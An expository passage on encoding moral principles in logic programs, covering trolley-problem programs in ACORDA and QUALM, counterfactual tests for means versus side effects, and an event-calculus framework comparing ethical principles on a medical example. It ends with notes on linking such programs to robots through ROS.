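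The verdicts reflect people's opinions, and people disagree about the Loop case. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a psychology study in which 56% of respondents found turning the trolley permissible there, and report that most moral philosophers agree. Philosophers disagree even about the Bystander case. Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher who once defended turning the trolley, later argued that it is wrong. *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023) rejects her later view.

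### The ACORDA program

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran the cases in ACORDA, a system built on Prolog that tries out each available action, works out the consequences and then chooses among the results. Here is their Bystander program, slightly shortened, with some variables renamed and `:-` in place of ACORDA's own arrow:

```
side_track.
human(john).
on_side(john).
expect(watching).
expect(throwing_switch) :- side_track.
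train_straight :- consider(watching).
turn_side :- consider(throwing_switch).
end(die(5)) :- train_straight.
kill(1) :- turn_side, on_side(Person), human(Person).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) :- turn_side, kill(N).
```

The `expect` clauses list the abducibles, here the two actions open to Hank, the man at the switch. `consider(A)` is true while the program is trying out action `A`, and a further declaration stops it from trying both at once. The `end` clauses describe how the story turns out. In the last one, `ni_kill(N)` means that the action kills N people but not intentionally, while `i_kill(N)` is the label for intentional killing.

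The moral part of the program has two constraints, which ACORDA writes with the head `falsum`, and a definition:

```
:- not observed_end.
:- intentional_killing.
intentional_killing :- end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
```

`observed_end` is true if the story has any ending, so the first constraint makes the program follow every action through to its outcome. The second removes every candidate that involves intentional killing. A preference step then compares the deaths in the candidates that remain:

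```
elim([end(die(LetDie))]) :-
    exists([end(save_men, ni_kill(Killed))]), LetDie > Killed.
elim([end(save_men, ni_kill(Killed))]) :-
    exists([end(die(LetDie))]), LetDie =< Killed.
```

The first of these clauses eliminates watching if it leads to more deaths than some permissible rescue. The second eliminates a rescue that leads to at least as many deaths as watching.

For Bystander, the program runs as follows:

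1. It tries `watching`. The trolley goes straight on, which gives `end(die(5))`.
2. It tries `throwing_switch`. The trolley turns, and since John is human and on the side track, `kill(1)` follows. The ending is `end(save_men, ni_kill(1))`.
3. Neither ending contains `i_kill`, so both candidates pass the constraints.
4. Five deaths are more than one, so the preference step eliminates watching. Hank should throw the switch.

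In Footbridge, Ian is standing next to John on the bridge. The clauses for watching are the same as before, and these replace the rest:

```
human(john).
heavy(john).
stand_near(john).
expect(shove(Object)) :- stand_near(Object).
on_track(Object) :- consider(shove(Object)).
stop_train(Object) :- heavy(Object), on_track(Object).
kill(1) :- on_track(Object), human(Object).
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) :- stop_train(Object), human(Object), kill(N).
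```

When the program tries `shove(john)`, the fifth clause puts John on the track. `stop_train(john)` follows because he is heavy, and `kill(1)` follows because he is human. The last clause combines these into `end(save_men, i_kill(1))`, which counts as an intentional killing, so the constraint removes the candidate. Watching is the only candidate left, so the preference step has nothing to compare it with, and Ian watches while the five die.

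Pereira and Saptawijaya also put a heavy rock on the bridge beside John. Two more clauses assign the ending `end(save_men, ni_kill(0))` to shoving the rock. This ending satisfies the constraint and is better than five deaths, so Ian shoves the rock.

Because the constraint acts before the comparison, the number of lives at stake can't justify an intentional killing. Ian would leave John on the bridge even if the trolley were heading for five thousand people. The preference step is slightly stricter than the doctrine. If turning the trolley would save one person and kill another, the fourth condition allows it, but `LetDie =< Killed` eliminates it.

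The programs reproduce the majority verdict in all six cases. This is weak evidence that they would do so in a new case, since Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a separate program for each case and already knew the verdict it should give.

### Triple effect and the Loop case

Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect revises the doctrine of double effect to permit turning the trolley in the Loop case. Kamm distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm will occur from acting *because* it will occur. The first is still impermissible, but the second can be permissible even when the good result depends on the harm.

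On this view, the agent in the Loop case turns the trolley to remove the threat to the five on the main track. Turning it creates a new problem, because the side track leads back to them, but hitting the man on the side track will stop the trolley. The agent turns the trolley because it will hit him, since turning it would otherwise be pointless, but not in order to hit him. If the side track were empty and the agent also shoved a man onto it, the only purpose of the shove would be to have the trolley hit him, so both doctrines forbid the shove.

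Under double effect, the ACORDA program for the Loop case works like the one for Footbridge. A heavy human slows the trolley, the ending gets the label `i_kill(1)`, and the constraint removes it. For triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya rewrote the program. A two-way choice settles whether the man is already on the side track or the track is empty, and shoving a man onto it is possible only if it is empty. There are two new labels for the endings in which the five survive:

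```
end(save_men, standing_hitting) :- man_stand_sidetrack, turn_side.
end(save_men, placing_hitting) :- place_man_sidetrack, turn_side.
intentional_killing :- end(save_men, placing_hitting).
```

The program now considers five possibilities:

| Side track | What the agent does | Outcome | Passes the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| man already there | watches | five die | yes |
| man already there | throws the switch | the man dies | yes |
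| empty | watches | five die | yes |
| empty | throws the switch | the trolley comes round and five die | yes |
| empty | throws the switch and shoves a man onto the track | the man dies | no |

After the preference step, the agent throws the switch if the man is already on the track and watches if the track is empty. The verdict on the Loop case has changed from impermissible to permissible. Adding one clause that makes `standing_hitting` an intentional killing as well would change it back to impermissible.

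The paper doesn't include the preference rule behind this result. The published rule compares deaths only in endings labelled `ni_kill`, and this program has no such endings.

Pereira and Saptawijaya explain the difference with an ACORDA feature called inspection, which checks whether something is already true without assuming any further action. If inspection shows that the man is already on the side track, the agent is only making use of his presence. If he can get there only through an extra action, the agent is arranging for the trolley to hit him. This test only approximates Kamm's distinction. An agent who turned the trolley because it wanted the man dead would be acting in order that he be hit, and the program would still permit it.

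### The programmer's labels

Berreby and colleagues object that the moral distinction is written into these programs. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), they argue that the programs use action-specific statements to label a killing as intentional or not, when they should infer this from the situation and the ethical rules. The programs also state the link between an action and its consequences instead of inferring it. Berreby and colleagues add that each new dilemma needs an entirely new program, even when it shares features with an old one.

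The first objection applies fully to the Bystander program. Its last clause gives the label `ni_kill` to any killing that results from turning the trolley. If the programmer had typed `i_kill` instead, the program's output would have been that Hank should watch, even though the facts about tracks and people were the same.

The objection is less fair to the other five cases under double effect. In those, the label is `i_kill` if a human stops or slows the trolley and `ni_kill` if an inanimate object does. These two clauses form a rough theory of what it is to use someone as a means. They appear almost unchanged in all five programs, so a programmer could probably merge much of the code.

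The theory is too rough to rely on, because the clause for `i_kill` doesn't check that the person who stops the trolley is the person who dies. Suppose a programmer added a rescuer who climbs aboard and pulls the brake, and the jolt kills a passenger. The program would classify the rescue as an intentional killing, because a human stopped the trolley and somebody died.

Pereira and Saptawijaya later acknowledged part of the problem, writing that a constraint against impermissible actions works only if the programmer describes the situation in enough detail for it to apply. Berreby and colleagues use clauses that derive causal chains, which the next section covers. They concede that their framework handles intention only implicitly.

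### Asking what would have happened otherwise

QUALM, a later system by Pereira and Saptawijaya, tests whether a harm is a means by evaluating a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the harm, instead of using labels for intention. In the trolley cases, it checks whether the five would have been saved if the trolley had not hit the man. If not, hitting him was a means to saving them and the action is impermissible; otherwise, hitting him was a side effect.

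The program needs only clauses about what causes what. In this style, Bystander becomes:

```
diverted :- throw.
saved :- diverted.
hit :- diverted, man_on_side_track.
man_on_side_track.
```

QUALM answers the question in three steps, adapted from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl on causation:

1. **Explain what happened.** The trolley hit the man and the five survived. The abducible `throw` accounts for both, so the program adds it as a fact.
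2. **Change one thing.** The program adds the condition `not make_not(hit)` to the clause for `hit`, then adds the fact `make_not(hit)`. This blocks the clause, so the trolley no longer hits the man, although Hank still throws the switch.
3. **See what follows.** `throw` still implies `diverted`, and `diverted` still implies `saved`.

The five would have been saved anyway, so hitting the man was a side effect and Hank may throw the switch.

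The second step matters because the more ordinary way for the trolley to miss the man is for Hank to leave the switch alone. The five would then have died, and the test would have wrongly classified the side effect as a means. Blocking the one clause removes only the harm and keeps Hank's action.

For Footbridge, the clauses form a single chain:

```
man_on_track :- shove.
hit :- man_on_track.
stopped :- hit.
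saved :- stopped.
```

The explanation is now `shove`. With `hit` blocked, nothing implies `stopped`, so nothing implies `saved`. Hitting the man was therefore the means of saving the five, and Ian may not shove him.

The published examples include a pair of wartime cases with the same contrast, though not Footbridge itself. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war, and kills the same number of civilians nearby. If the civilians had not died, the war would have continued in the first case but ended in the second, so the test permits only the tactical bombing.

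One program can also cover more than one trolley case. In an example from Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, an agent turns the trolley in fog, believing that the side track is straight. Simplified, the two clauses that matter are:

```
saved :- side_track(straight), diverted.
saved :- side_track(loop), hit(X), heavy_enough(X).
```

While the agent believes that the track is straight, only the first clause applies, and hitting the man is a side effect. When the fog lifts and the agent sees that the track loops back, the second clause applies, and hitting the man is intended harm. This change requires one new fact and no new label. The agent can also defend its earlier decision as permissible given what it believed at the time.

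For triple effect, QUALM checks a second counterfactual, whether the trolley would have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. In the Loop case nobody pushed him and he was hit anyway, so triple effect permits turning the trolley. When the agent has to push a man onto an empty loop, the man would not have been hit without the push, so both doctrines forbid the plan.

### Where the counterfactual test struggles

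The result depends on which event the programmer chooses as the harm. Suppose we add the clause `dead :- hit.` to the Footbridge program and ask whether the five would have been saved if the man had not died. Blocking `dead` leaves `hit`, `stopped` and `saved` unchanged, so the five would still be saved, and shoving him becomes permissible. Ian needs the man's body to stop the trolley, but he doesn't need him to die. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because being hit by a trolley seems too close to being killed for the difference to excuse anybody. A designer can avoid this mistake by testing the death and every harmful event that leads to it, but still has to decide which events count as harmful.

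The test also fails when there is a backup cause. The paper on counterfactuals gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a barbecue could have started. If both were present, the fire would have started without the lightning, so the test doesn't count the lightning as a cause. Similarly, if Ian shoves two heavy men off the bridge and either could stop the trolley alone, the five would have survived if only one of the men had been hit. Each death therefore looks like a side effect when tested separately. Pereira and Saptawijaya handle a similar case, in which two allied countries bomb civilians together, by supposing that neither country had killed the civilians. For Ian, that means asking what would have happened if the trolley had hit neither man.

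Combining the harms doesn't help if the backup is harmless. In a variation on Man-in-front, the man in front of the rock is heavy enough to stop the trolley himself. His body stops it, but the rock would have stopped it if he hadn't been there, so the test classifies his death as a side effect. That is right only if the agent was relying on the rock rather than the man, and the program has no information about this.

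The same gap appears in the bombing cases. The philosopher Di Nucci points out that if the two bombers differ in their causal beliefs, the tactical bomber might have acted like the terror bomber had she shared the terror bomber's beliefs. The test examines the causal route to the goal, so it can't distinguish a reluctant bomber from one who would gladly have killed the civilians to achieve that goal. This matters less for a robot whose goals are all written in its program than for a person whose motives others have to guess.

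The test for triple effect also depends on how the action is named. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe an agent who pushes a heavy cart onto the looping track, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. They argue that triple effect permits the push, because the trolley would have hit the man even if the agent had not performed the action `push(fat_man)`. The action that put him on the track was `push(cart)`. But if the agent knows about the man, and the cart is too light to stop the trolley without him, pushing the cart is a way of pushing the man, and the answer to the second question still permits it.

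The published example doesn't need triple effect. In Saptawijaya and Pereira's clauses, the cart alone is heavy enough to stop the trolley, so hitting the man in the cart is a side effect and double effect already permits the push. They nonetheless state that the five would not have been saved if the trolley had not hit the man.

Finally, the counterfactual test only distinguishes means from side effects. If ten people were on the side track in Bystander, their deaths would still be a side effect, so Hank's action would pass the test even though it would kill ten people to save five. A program that uses the test also needs a step that compares the harm with the good, as in ACORDA.

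### Uncertain facts and uncertain intentions

All these programs treat the consequences of an action as certain. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, adds probabilities, using a system later called Probabilistic EPA. In its version of Bystander, the five people on the track may help one another to escape. Each has a 60% chance of getting help and, if helped, still has a 40% chance of dying. Anyone who gets no help dies.

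Each person therefore dies with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get 0.54 and compares it with the one certain death on the side track. Since 0.54 is less than 1, Hank watches. If the chance of dying despite help rises to 60%, the probability that all five die becomes 0.254. Five times that is 1.27, which is more than 1, so Hank throws the switch.

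This calculation leaves out every outcome in which some of the five die and others escape. In the first version, watching leads to 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 expected deaths, so the program selects an action that lets about three people die to spare one. If it compared expected deaths, Hank would throw the switch no matter how useful the help was, because the people who get no help already account for two expected deaths.

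Han and colleagues also consider a court that has to judge Ian after the event. Nobody saw what happened on the bridge, and he may have bumped into the man by accident. The program estimates the probability that the shove was intentional, based on whether Ian was running and whether the bridge was slippery. The verdict is guilty beyond reasonable doubt if the probability is above 0.95, and not guilty if it is below 0.6. The probability is 0.97 if he wasn't running and the bridge was dry, which makes him guilty, but only 0.05 if he was running on a slippery bridge, which makes him not guilty.

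The program gives no verdict when the probability falls between the two thresholds, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence. A criminal court that could get no more evidence would have to acquit. The programmer supplies the probabilities, which concern only whether Ian meant to shove the man. Whether he was using the man as a means is a separate question, but the program assumes he was if the shove was intentional. An investigator using such a program after a robot accident would need to know both how likely it is that the robot chose the action and whether its plan depended on the harm.

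## Deriving consequences and comparing ethical principles

In most of the trolley programs, a programmer wrote down in advance how many people each action kills. Berreby and colleagues, who objected to labelling killings as intentional by hand, wanted a program to derive consequences from general facts about what each event changes. Their 2017 framework divides the task among four modules, and a programmer can replace one without rewriting the rest:

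- The action model works out what happens after each action that the agent could take.
- The causal model works out which of those events are consequences of the action.
- The model of the good rates events as good or bad and gives them weights.
- The model of the right applies ethical principles and marks each action as permissible or impermissible.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so people who disagree about right and wrong can share them.

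### Events and their consequences

The action model is a form of the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 for reasoning about change. The event calculus represents events, which happen at particular times, and fluents, which are properties that can change, such as whether a floor is wet. Researchers still use and extend it. In an example from *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026), a query for when a light is on returns the interval between times 10 and 20. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP*, by Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), combines the event calculus with an extension of ASP.

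Berreby and colleagues count time in whole steps and try out each action in its own simulation. With some names changed, and without the label that says which simulation is meant, their clauses for fluents are roughly:

```
holds(F, 0) :- initially(F).
holds(F, T+1) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), fluent(F).
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), time(T), not nonInertial(F), not ended(F, T).
ended(F, T) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, neg(F)).
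```

The third clause keeps a fluent true until some event ends it. Without it, the programmer would have to list everything that each event leaves unchanged. Fluents marked `nonInertial` last for only one step.

Facts of the form `prec(F, E)` list the preconditions of an event, meaning the fluents that must be true before it can happen:

```
missing(E, T) :- prec(F, E), time(T), not holds(F, T).
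possible(E, T) :- event(E), time(T), not missing(E, T).
occurs(E, T) :- auto(E), possible(E, T).
occurs(E, T) :- act(E), possible(E, T), performs(Agent, E, T).
```

An automatic event happens whenever its preconditions are true, while an action also needs an agent to perform it. Suppose a care robot spills water at time 0, so the floor is wet from time 1. Slipping is an automatic event whose preconditions are that the floor is wet and that Omar is walking on it, so he slips as soon as both are true.

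The program must also determine what the robot caused. Other events can change the world too, so the program can't attribute every difference between the world before and after the robot's action to the robot. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* gives the example of a hitman who shoots one of the people in the trolley problem before the trolley turns. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the death to the person at the switch.

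Berreby and colleagues instead follow the chain of events:

```
cons(E, T, F) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), holds(F, T+1).
cons(F, T, E) :- occurs(E, T), prec(F, E), holds(F, T).
cons(E1, T1, E3) :- cons(E1, T1, C), cons(C, T2, E3),
    event(E1), event(E3), T2 > T1.
```

The wet floor is a consequence of the spill, and Omar's slip is a consequence of the wet floor. The last clause therefore makes the slip a consequence of the spill.

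That clause can also join causal links that don't belong together. Suppose a nurse mops up the water at time 1, a pipe leaks onto the same floor at time 3, and Omar slips at time 4. The spill made the floor wet, a wet floor led to the slip, and 4 is later than 0, so the program still concludes that the robot's spill caused the fall. The clause should also require that no event ended the fluent in between. The problem doesn't arise in the medical example below because no fluent there ends and then starts again from another cause.

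### Rating events and judging actions

The model of the good can rate events by values or by rights. In these clauses, `X` is the number of people the event involves:

```
good(E, X, V) :- effect(E, involves(X)), effect(E, displays(V)), value(V).
bad(E, X, V) :- effect(E, involves(X)), effect(E, neg(displays(V))), value(V).

good(E, X, R) :- effect(E, involves(X)), not effect(E, neg(R)), right(R).
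bad(E, X, R) :- effect(E, involves(X)), effect(E, neg(R)), right(R).
```

An event that neither displays a value nor goes against it is neutral. With rights, an event that involves people is bad if it violates the right and good if it doesn't, so it is never neutral.

To weigh an event, the program multiplies the number of people by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right, then subtracts the bad total from the good. The weight of an action is the sum of the weights of its consequences.

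The model of the right contains eight principles, each written as clauses for `imp(Principle, Action)`, which means that the action is impermissible. Everything else is permissible by default:

```
per(benCosts, A) :- act(A), not imp(benCosts, A).
```

### Three treatments for one disease

A doctor has 100 patients with a disease that is hard to live with, and can give them one of three experimental treatments:

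| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Weight by values | Weight by rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. The program represents this with a clause that makes each death under Gamma benefit another patient. When the doctor gives Gamma at time 0, 20 patients recover at time 1, 30 die and 20 stay as they were. Another 30 patients recover at time 2 after receiving transplants. By the causal clauses, all these events are consequences of giving Gamma, and the later cures are also consequences of the deaths.

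In the version with values, the only value is helpfulness. Curing displays it, killing goes against it, and leaving a patient unchanged does neither. In the version with rights, the only right is the right to life. An unchanged patient is still alive, so every unchanged patient adds one to the weight. The eight principles then permit these treatments:

| Principle | A treatment is impermissible if | Permitted, by values | Permitted, by rights |
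|---|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | it has bad consequences and no good ones | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another treatment's worst | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs | its weight is negative | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | another treatment has a greater weight | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | the rule it falls under has a negative total weight | all three | all three |
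| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it affects someone in a way that isn't its aim | none | none |
| Doctrine of double effect | it is bad in itself, a harm leads to a good, or its weight is negative | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

The doctrine of double effect forbids Gamma in both versions because the deaths lead to cures. It forbids Alpha only in the version with values, where Alpha's weight is negative. Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha because all three treatments fall under a single rule, "uncertain cures", with a total of −5 + 5 + 20 = 20.

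Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma, which cures the most people, to Alpha, which kills the fewest, because the definition of what is good has changed. The utilitarian clause and the information about the treatments stay the same. The main advantage of separate modules is that people can tell whether two doctors disagree about medicine, about what is good or about what is right. They couldn't tell this from a program that stored one verdict for each treatment.

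### A principle with two names

The table has Alpha as impermissible under double effect with values. The clauses printed in the same paper would permit it. Here are the relevant ones, slightly shortened and reordered:

```
imp(benCosts, A) :- weightAct(A, N), N < 0.
per(dde, A) :- act(A), not imp(dde3, A), not imp(dde2, A), not imp(dde1, A).
imp(dde3, A) :- imp(benefitsCosts, A).
```

The double-effect clause for proportionality refers to `benefitsCosts`, but the rule's name is `benCosts`. For Alpha, the program runs as follows:

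1. Alpha's weight is −5, so `imp(benCosts, give(alpha))` is true.
2. No clause has `imp(benefitsCosts, ...)` as its head, so `imp(dde3, give(alpha))` can't be derived.
3. Giving the drug isn't bad in itself, and Alpha's deaths lead to nothing good, so `dde1` and `dde2` don't apply either.
4. All three `not` conditions succeed, and Alpha is permissible.

The published table presumably came from code in which the names match. A solver can warn that no clause defines a condition, but it still returns a normal-looking answer set. Beta and Gamma get the right verdicts, and so do all three treatments in the version with rights, where no weight is negative. Because permission is the default, a typo in a prohibition makes the program more permissive.

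Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version from 2018, renames the rule `benC` but still refers to `benefitsCosts`. It also adds a second value, respect for the dead, which transplants go against. Gamma's 30 transplants should lower its weight from 20 to −10, so that act utilitarianism chooses Beta. But the printed program declares the value as `respectTDead` and uses `respectDead` in the clause about transplants. When run as printed, the program never counts the transplants as bad, and act utilitarianism still chooses Gamma.

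Two constraints would expose these mistakes:

```
:- per(dde, A), imp(benCosts, A).
:- displays(E, X, neg(V)), not value(V).
```

The French version shows that double effect is stricter than benefits versus costs, so the first constraint requires every action that double effect permits to pass the benefits-versus-costs test too. With the misnamed rule, Alpha violates this constraint and the program has no answer set. The second constraint, written for the French version's notation, rules out any violation of an undeclared value.

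### Trying the principles on other cases

The medical example was designed to make the principles give different verdicts, so producing the expected verdicts is only a limited test of the clauses. Small changes to the example reveal several problems.

Suppose the doctor can also give a placebo, which leaves all 100 patients unchanged. In the version with rights, the placebo's weight is 100, so act utilitarianism prefers it to every real treatment. The French version removes this problem by not counting the mere absence of a violation as good. Instead, an event is good if it restores what the right protects, and preventing a bad event is also good.

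The placebo also illustrates Berreby and colleagues' distinction between relative and independent principles. Adding an option can change whether an existing one is permissible under a relative principle, such as act utilitarianism, but not under an independent principle, such as benefits versus costs. A principle that picks the best available option always permits something, but one that sets a fixed standard can reject every option, as the Kantian rule and the code of conduct do here.

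The Kantian clause is the least convincing of the eight:

```
imp(kant, A) :- act(A), cons(A, T, E), not aim(A, E), effect(E, involves(X)).
```

Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as a means. The clause equates being valued as an end with being the aim of an action, so it forbids every effect on a person that isn't the action's aim. The only declared aim of the treatments is to cure, so a medicine that cures 99 patients and leaves one unchanged is impermissible. If the programmer declared killing as the aim of a poison, giving it would be permissible even though it kills all 100.

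The French version narrows the clause to bad effects, so the medicine now passes. The poison passes too. Beta still fails, although nobody uses the patients who die under it. Only Gamma uses people as a means in the ordinary sense. A better clause would rule out actions in which harm to a person leads to the agent's aim.

The double-effect clause has a related weakness because it forbids any harm that leads to any good. Suppose that under Beta, an organ from one patient who dies goes automatically to another patient, who recovers. The program now forbids Beta, even though it saves one more person than before. The doctor would have chosen Beta anyway for its 30 direct cures, but the program has no record of which cures the doctor was relying on.

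Other verdicts depend on how the programmer divides up the events. In the 2017 program, the death of Alpha's 20 patients is one event with a weight of −20. Alpha's worst consequence is then the least bad, so the principle permits only Alpha. The French version puts the patients into 20 groups of five and treats each group's death as a separate event. The worst consequence of every treatment is then the death of five people, so the same principle permits all three. Berreby and colleagues add an alternative clause that totals the harm first, and with this clause the principle again permits only Alpha.

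Rule utilitarianism depends in the same way on which actions share a rule. The French version puts Alpha under one rule and Beta and Gamma under another, based on how the drugs were tested, and Alpha becomes impermissible. The 2017 clauses also contain an arithmetical error, which the French version corrects. They store the weights under each rule without the names of the actions, so two actions with the same weight count only once. If three actions weighed 8, −5 and −5, the total should be −2, but the program would get 3 and permit all of them.

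The programmer still has to set the weights. Berreby and colleagues describe cures minus deaths as the net gain in lives saved, but a cure doesn't always save a life, because patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged survive. If a death counted twice as much as a cure, the weights by values would be −25, −20 and −10, and both benefits versus costs and double effect would forbid every treatment. If a death counted more than three and a half times as much as a cure, Alpha would be the right choice under act utilitarianism. The French version lets the programmer set separate weights for doing good and doing harm.

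### Omissions and prevented harm

The 2017 program doesn't assess the option of giving no treatment, the obvious alternative when a principle forbids all three. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) adds omissions as events. An agent omits an action when the action is possible, no higher-priority event prevents it, and the agent doesn't perform it. Each omission is of a particular action, so somebody who stands idle beside a drowning child and a ringing telephone omits at least two actions.

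An omission changes nothing in the world, but the program treats it as causing the opposite of what the action would cause. If turning off a light makes it dark, omitting to turn it off is a cause of the light staying on. This lets the program trace a harm back to an agent who could have stopped it.

The paper also replaces the single notion of consequence with four relations. They depend on whether the outcome happens and on whether it involves somebody's choice:

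| | Automatic event | Another action or omission |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome happens | causes | enables |
| The outcome doesn't happen | prevents | excludes |

If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm.

This distinction would affect the verdict on Gamma. The French version treats the transplants as automatic, so giving Gamma means committing to the whole protocol. If a surgeon chose whether to operate, the deaths would only enable the transplants. The 30 later cures would no longer be consequences of giving Gamma, whose weight by values would fall from 20 to −10. Legal theorists disagree about such cases. Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that a person who enables someone else's wrong doesn't cause it, whereas John Gardner holds that complicity is a kind of causing. Berreby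 and colleagues show that one extra clause, simplified here, implements Gardner's view:

```
causes(E, T1, U) :- event(E), auto(U),
    enables(E, T1, I), causes(I, T2, U), T1 < T2.
```

With this clause, the cures count as consequences of giving Gamma again, and the deaths count as causes of the cures.

Prevention needs its own clauses because a prevented event never appears in the record of what happened. With only the 2017 causal clauses, the death on the side track is the only consequence of turning the trolley for anyone. The five people on the main track remain alive, which doesn't count as a consequence, so even the principle against purely detrimental actions would forbid throwing the switch.

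An event prevents an automatic event only if it ends one of the automatic event's preconditions, directly or through a chain of other automatic events. All the other preconditions must also hold, and the automatic event must not happen anyway. Because the other preconditions must hold, a driver who stops on an empty road does not count as preventing a collision.

The French version applies an earlier form of these clauses to a trolley case with two people on the side track. Pushing a man off the bridge kills one person to save five, a net gain of four lives, while turning the trolley kills two to save five, a net gain of three. Act utilitarianism therefore permits only the push, whereas double effect forbids it because the man's death is what prevents the other deaths, and permits only turning the trolley.

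The refined model can also explore what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. It asks four questions about a choice that led to an outcome:

- If the choice had been different and everyone had otherwise acted as before, would the outcome still have happened?
- Could any other choices have led to it?
- Without the choice, was the outcome bound to happen whatever anyone did?
- Did the choice make the outcome unavoidable?

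A cook lights an oven and leaves, and a fire starts. If nobody else could enter the kitchen, lighting the oven made the fire unavoidable. If the cook expected a baker to turn the oven off and the baker never came, lighting it did not make the fire unavoidable. The cook caused the fire in both cases, but seems more to blame in the first.

To answer these questions, the program simulates alternative histories. In one example, Paul gives first aid to an injured driver, takes the driver to safety and calls for help. The program simulates leaving out each step and follows any new choices that appear, such as offering physiotherapy to a driver who has only partly recovered. This gives four alternative histories. Each additional independent choice can double the number of histories.

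The 2018 paper leaves cases where an outcome has more causes than necessary to later work. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* addresses them, using the example of two factories that discharge waste into a lake. Either discharge is enough to leave a village without drinking water. If one factory starts first and the water becomes unusable, only that factory is a cause, but if they start together, both are. The previous section's counterfactual test fails in both cases because the village would still have lost its water if one factory had not discharged waste. The paper instead uses the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. It proves that its ASP translation derives exactly the causes that its definition specifies, assuming that the effects of actions are certain and that time moves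 in steps.

### Ranking principles and judging other agents

Berreby and colleagues compare principles but don't choose among them. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) give each agent an order of preference among principles. Their model starts with the agent's beliefs and desires, works out which actions are possible, desirable and moral, and then tests the actions against the principles.

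In their demonstration, an agent called Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and believes that generosity to the poor is moral. His highest-ranked principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral, and no action satisfies it. Only giving to Paul, the one poor person he knows of, satisfies his second principle, so the program selects that action. Stealing from Prince John satisfies only lower-ranked principles.

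This method can choose among the three treatments even when a principle forbids all of them. Using the value-based verdicts, an agent that ranks Kant's formula first, double effect second and act utilitarianism third chooses Beta, because no treatment satisfies Kant's formula and only Beta satisfies double effect. An agent that ranks act utilitarianism first chooses Gamma, and one that ranks the least bad consequence first chooses Alpha. Whoever ranks the principles therefore determines which treatment the agent chooses.

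Cointe and colleagues also want agents to judge one another, for example when deciding whether to cooperate. An agent can judge blindly, using only its own beliefs and principles, or it can substitute some or all of the other agent's. Little John gives to Peter. Robin believes that only Paul is poor, so he judges Little John unethical. With Little John's beliefs, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judges him ethical. The clauses for blind judgment are, in essence:

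```
judges(A, ethical, B) :- ethicalJudgment(_, A, X, C), done(B, X, C), A != B.
judges(A, unethical, B) :- done(B, _, _), agent(A), A != B,
    not judges(A, ethical, B).
```

Here an agent is unethical by default, unless the program can show otherwise. If Little John has no money and waits, Robin still judges him unethical, because Robin himself could have given to Paul.

The clauses also classify the agent as a whole. If Little John gives to Paul and then robs Marian, the program classifies him as ethical because of the gift, and no longer derives that he is unethical. Recording the action in each verdict would keep the robbery separate from the gift. The second clause could also be replaced with one that requires evidence that Little John did something forbidden and could have done otherwise. Robin would then no longer condemn him for being poor.

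## Connecting the program to a robot

In every example so far, somebody typed in the facts. On a robot, other software has to produce the facts from sensor data, often several times a second, and turn the program's verdicts into movement.

### One turn of the loop

A robot that checks its actions with a logic program repeats a cycle like this one:

1. Perception software turns readings from cameras, microphones and other sensors into facts such as `asks(ada, open(curtains))`.
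2. A planner or a learned controller lists the actions that the robot could take next.
3. The logic program applies its rules to the facts and removes every forbidden action from the list.
4. The controller picks the remaining action that it rates highest, and the robot performs it.
5. If no action remains, the robot falls back on the least bad one, or on a default such as stopping and calling a person.

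The third step covers prohibitions, but a duty works more like a goal. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, once the program derives the obligation to open the curtains, the robot starts a planning task to ensure they are open at some later time.

Many research robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages. The same paper names two links between ROS and logic programming. KnowRob, with its RosProlog interface, lets other programs on the robot send queries to Prolog. ROSoClingo connects ROS to the ASP solver clingo, so an ASP program can send actions to the robot and react to their results. Prolog is convenient for a question about one action, such as whether the robot may open the curtains now, while ASP is better suited to choosing a sequence of actions.

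### Filters

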